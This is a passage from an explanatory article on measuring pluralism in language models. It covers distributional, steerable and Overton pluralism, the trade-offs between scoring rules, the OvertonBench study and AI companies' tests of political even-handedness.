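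**Steerable pluralism** requires the model to answer from a stated perspective, such as a religious tradition, a political philosophy or the outlook of a particular group. This lets users choose the perspective, although someone still has to decide which ones to allow. A change in the model's answers doesn't show that they match the perspective, so an evaluator needs independent evidence of what the perspective implies. Suppose 70% of a group supports a policy, and the model answers yes 50% of the time by default and 100% of the time when asked to answer as a member of the group. Its answers moved in the right direction, but the error rose from 20 percentage points to 30.

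Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring this change in distance. They also recommend testing the model on questions where groups agree, since a model that produces differences between them there is stereotyping. If the perspective is a moral theory, there are no survey shares to compare with, so people who know the theory have to judge the answers.

Current training may make models harder to steer. In their work on Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues gave models examples to adapt to, such as one person's earlier answers. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in seven.

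A model that gives a single answer can stay neutral or give a considered view. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets objectivity as the default for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude to discuss controversial topics without taking sides. An evaluator can test for neutrality by swapping the sides in a prompt and checking whether the model treats them alike.

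A considered answer is the conclusion that the best arguments support, so q puts all its probability on one option, and a model that has collapsed onto that option is ideal. Ordinary accuracy would be the right score if people agreed on an answer key, but they don't, so evaluators have to rely on expert judgments of the model's reasoning.

Most research concerns distributional and steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that specified both an aim and the people who define success. These included 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and four of Overton pluralism, counting a work more than once if it tested several combinations. One likely reason for the few Overton tests is that researchers have to collect and check a set of reasonable views, while survey shares already exist.

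### For and against matching a population

The case for matching is strongest in simulation. A health agency that tests a vaccination campaign on simulated people needs them to hold false beliefs about vaccines as often as real people do. Correcting those beliefs would make the simulation useless. Sorensen and colleagues give piloting surveys and modeling social systems as similar uses.

The argument from representation is more contested. If millions of people ask one model about a moral question and it always gives the most popular answer, it may push them all toward that answer. A model that matched the public would at least give minority answers as often as the public does. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity and that exposure to different ideas improves deliberation.

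But each user typically sees only one draw. With a 60/30/10 target, two people who ask the same question get different answers 54% of the time, and neither learns that the other answers exist. Only someone who sees many conversations would notice the diversity. A person who wants advice about a dying parent also has little reason to accept an opinion chosen at random, even if the draw is fair.

A supporter of matching could reply that the model should describe the distribution, for example by saying that about 60% of people think A and explaining why others disagree. This seems right, but the frequencies of the model's own answers would then no longer need to match the distribution. Such an answer is closer to Overton pluralism, and the evaluator should score the percentages it states.

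Models may already have moved toward presenting several views in one response. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) attributes most of the loss of variety after alignment training to the removal of irrelevant content and to longer responses that combine several of the base model's answers. A model's responses can therefore be similar across samples even though each one covers a wide range of views. The model can't combine views this way when it must pick A, B or C.

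**Common views can be false or harmful.** Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches the distribution would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. They suggest limiting the answers to reasonable ones before matching. If answer C is unreasonable, the 60/30/10 target for A, B and C becomes 67/33/0.

Someone then has to decide what is reasonable, and the definition Sorensen and colleagues give is open to dispute. Under it, an answer qualifies if a large part of the population agrees with it, so a popular false belief seems to qualify unless an extra restriction, such as a safety rule, excludes it. A window that is too wide creates false balance by presenting a weakly supported claim as equal to a strong one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that models of the time were poor at this.

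**Majorities can also be wrong about values.** A model matched to a society that accepted slavery would have defended slavery in most of its answers. This is a decisive objection to treating opinion shares as a guide to what is right. It doesn't show that a company's judgment is a better guide, since a company can be wrong too, and its error would reach every user. The objection also doesn't apply to a model that only reports what people think, so its force depends largely on whether users understand an answer as a report of opinion or as advice.

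### Which population?

Anyone who accepts matching still has to choose whose answers the model should match. In the survey data that Durmus and colleagues used, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians rated a strong economy above a good democracy. The target for a model used in both countries could be 41%, 83%, 62% if the countries are weighted equally, or a figure weighted by population or number of users. The model can match only one of these at a time, and a scoring rule can't determine which one to use.

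For a simulation or a local consultation, the task determines which population to match. A city that wants to know its residents' views should use its residents. Sorensen and colleagues raise the harder case of a general product such as ChatGPT and don't name a population for it. Weighting by users or by world population is a political choice about whose opinions count. The first would favor people who already have access to the product, and the second would give India and China about a third of the total weight.

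### What each score implies for minority views

After choosing q, the evaluator still has to decide which errors are worse. In this example, the target is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. The truncated model never answers C, while a second model shifts ten percentage points from A to B and gets C right. The Wasserstein column assumes that A, B and C are equally spaced on a scale.

| Model | KL divergence (log score) | Squared distance | Total variation | Wasserstein |
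|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated (65/35/0) | infinite | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Shifted (50/40/10) | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Squared distance penalizes a model less for omitting a view held by a tenth of the population than for misstating the split between the two larger groups. Total variation penalizes the two errors equally. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a model that omits the view. None of these results is a statistical mistake, because each score reflects a different judgment about what people are owed.

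The log score gives minority views only limited protection. The penalty is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a view in the target, but reducing a view held by 1% of people to a tenth of its proper share raises the expected loss by only 0.014 nats, less than the shifted model's error does. The penalty also applies to every view in the target, including abusive ones. A developer who thinks a model should never express a certain view should remove it from q and say so. Switching to a score that penalizes missing views less would hide that decision, and would also reduce the penalty for losing views the developer had no reason to exclude.

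**A distance on an ordered scale adds an assumption about how far apart opinions are.** Numbering the options 1, 2 and 3 treats the gaps between neighboring options as equal. With that numbering, the Wasserstein distance in the table ranks the truncated model below the shifted one. The ranking reverses if the gap between A and B is more than twice the gap between B and C. People may disagree about the size of these gaps. In a question about car-free streets, someone who thinks exemptions would ruin the policy might place "expand with exemptions" close to "keep current access", while a shopkeeper who needs deliveries might see a large difference between them.

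Measuring coverage requires a similar choice about how to weight views. Counting each view once gives a view held by 1% of people the same weight as one held by 60%, while weighting by popularity means rare views have almost no effect on the score. With equal weights, the score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides opinions. If the evaluator splits "expand with exemptions" into exemptions for residents and exemptions for deliveries, a response that covers only exemptions goes from covering one of three views to covering two of four.

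### Averages can hide groups

A model can match a population's distribution of answers while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe a model that swaps the preferences of two equally sized groups, one in which 80% prefer an answer and one in which 20% do. Its total variation distance is 0.6 for each group but zero for the whole population, because the two errors cancel.

Pooling the groups can make a model look better but never worse. Under squared distance, total variation, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, the distance for the whole population is never larger than the average of the group distances, weighted by group size. If the overall distance is large, the model is therefore wrong about at least one group, but it can still be wrong about particular groups when the overall distance is small.

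Scoring the groups separately prevents the cancellation, but the evaluator then has to combine the results. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the population and another 10%. The first model has a total variation of 0.02 for the large group and 0.50 for the small one, while the second model has 0.10 for both. Weighted by population, the first model is better, at 0.068 against 0.10. If the groups count equally, it is much worse, at 0.26 against 0.10, and if only the worst-served group counts, it is worse still, at 0.50 against 0.10. Wu and Bodhwani say none of these rules is right for every purpose, and they recommend reporting group sizes and uncertainty beside the scores.

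Errors of this kind can be systematic. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, turned the scores of seven open reward models into distributions over survey answers. The models' overall alignment with respondents varied widely, from 0.732 to 0.930 on one dataset. But on OpinionQA they tended to match the same demographic groups better than others, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Changing the reward model might therefore improve the average while leaving the same groups among the worst matched. The correlation was lower within some categories, such as ethnicity (0.30).

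### OvertonBench

Overton pluralism needs people to say whether a response represents them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 people in the United States, recruited to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, of which 15 are politically contentious and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant received three questions and did three things for each:

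1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated how well responses from eight models represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. This avoids using a text encoder to identify which opinions are the same. Participants approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups reflect real differences, with some overlap.

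A response covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the response an average rating of at least 4. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over questions, and a weighted version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, one model covered two of six viewpoints and the other seven models covered none. The first model's score was 0.33, but its weighted score was 0.66 because about two thirds of participants held the two views it covered.

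| | OvertonScore | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Viewpoints covered by at least one model | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| One viewpoint per question | 0.17 | – |
| Largest viewpoint only | – | 0.52 |

(Scores for individual models adjust for differences between questions.)

The models fell far short of covering everything, and their ranking is uncertain. On the unweighted score, only Gemma differed significantly from the average, and one such result among eight models is weak evidence. The order also depended on the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and was below average on the others, while DeepSeek V3 did the reverse. On the weighted score, a response that satisfied only the largest group would beat seven of the eight models.

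Small groups strongly influence the unweighted score. Each question had about 60 participants in an average of seven to ten groups, some with only one person. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight viewpoints. Claude's four were held by 6.8% of participants, or about one person each, while Llama's were held by 86.4%. The two responses get the same unweighted score, but it is hard to defend calling them equally pluralistic.

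The benchmark also departs from its own definition, which requires most holders of a view to feel represented. If three people in a group of five give a response 5 and the other two give it 1, the average is 3.4 and the view counts as missing. The score has no validity term, so adding views that nobody holds doesn't lower it. It is also unclear how close to 1 a readable response could score, since even the eight models' responses together reached only 0.69.

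Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them on the political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. The correlation is this high partly because each test replaced the ratings of only one model and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh to first. The automated benchmark may help to screen versions of one model, but it isn't reliable enough to show which company's model is more pluralistic.

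Other automatic scores also depend on the judge. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models to present several perspectives and scored them with software that checks whether one text implies another. An older system, Modular Pluralism, scored 9.0 to 31.4 on their measures with one version of the software and 34.8 to 60.3 with another. Their method scored higher with both versions, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

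Models can also cover fewer views once the user reveals their own belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds this drop by comparing open-ended answers with claims made by crowds of people. A benchmark that uses only neutral questions would miss it.

### Tests of political even-handedness

AI companies instead test whether a model responds equally well to requests from opposing political positions. Anthropic published its method in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing positions, such as asking for a persuasive essay in favor of each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two responses are equally helpful,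 detailed and well supported.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. But Claude ran with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that asked for even-handed behavior, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

The results also depend on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a large gap between their scores for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

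Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes further testing before the US midterm elections. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports scores of 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's test of political bias has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). A response scores higher if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, states political opinions as the model's own, covers one side more than another, or refuses without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged liberal prompts had the largest effect on the models.

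OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most responses in ordinary use have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were about politics, up to 1% of those political responses could show bias and the estimate would still be correct.

Neither test uses a population's distribution of opinion as a target q. Both companies average grades for single responses or pairs of responses, so a model that always gave the same response to a given prompt could get a perfect score. When a prompt asks for an argument for one side, Anthropic's test is closest to a test of steerable pluralism, because it checks whether the model follows the instruction equally well for either side. OpenAI's check for one-sided coverage is closer to Overton pluralism, but it doesn't use a survey to establish which views exist.

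Matching public opinion can conflict with being even-handed. A model that matched the public perfectly and answered in its own voice would state a political opinion every time, and OpenAI's test penalizes this whatever the opinion is. Treating two sides equally also ignores how many people are on each. If 80% of the public supports a policy, an even-handed model still makes an equally good case against it. That is appropriate when the model is a debating partner, but it would be a serious error when the model is simulating an electorate.

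A model can be even-handed without covering a range of views in each response. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, although both scored about 95% on even-handedness. A model can treat both parties equally by writing a one-sided essay for each on request, but a reader who asks for only one essay sees only one side.

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared those slant ratings with OvertonScores for the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared. The models that users rated as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. A correlation of that size could easily be chance with only seven models, but it is plausible because a bland, centrist answer that offends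 few people may also leave most of their views out.
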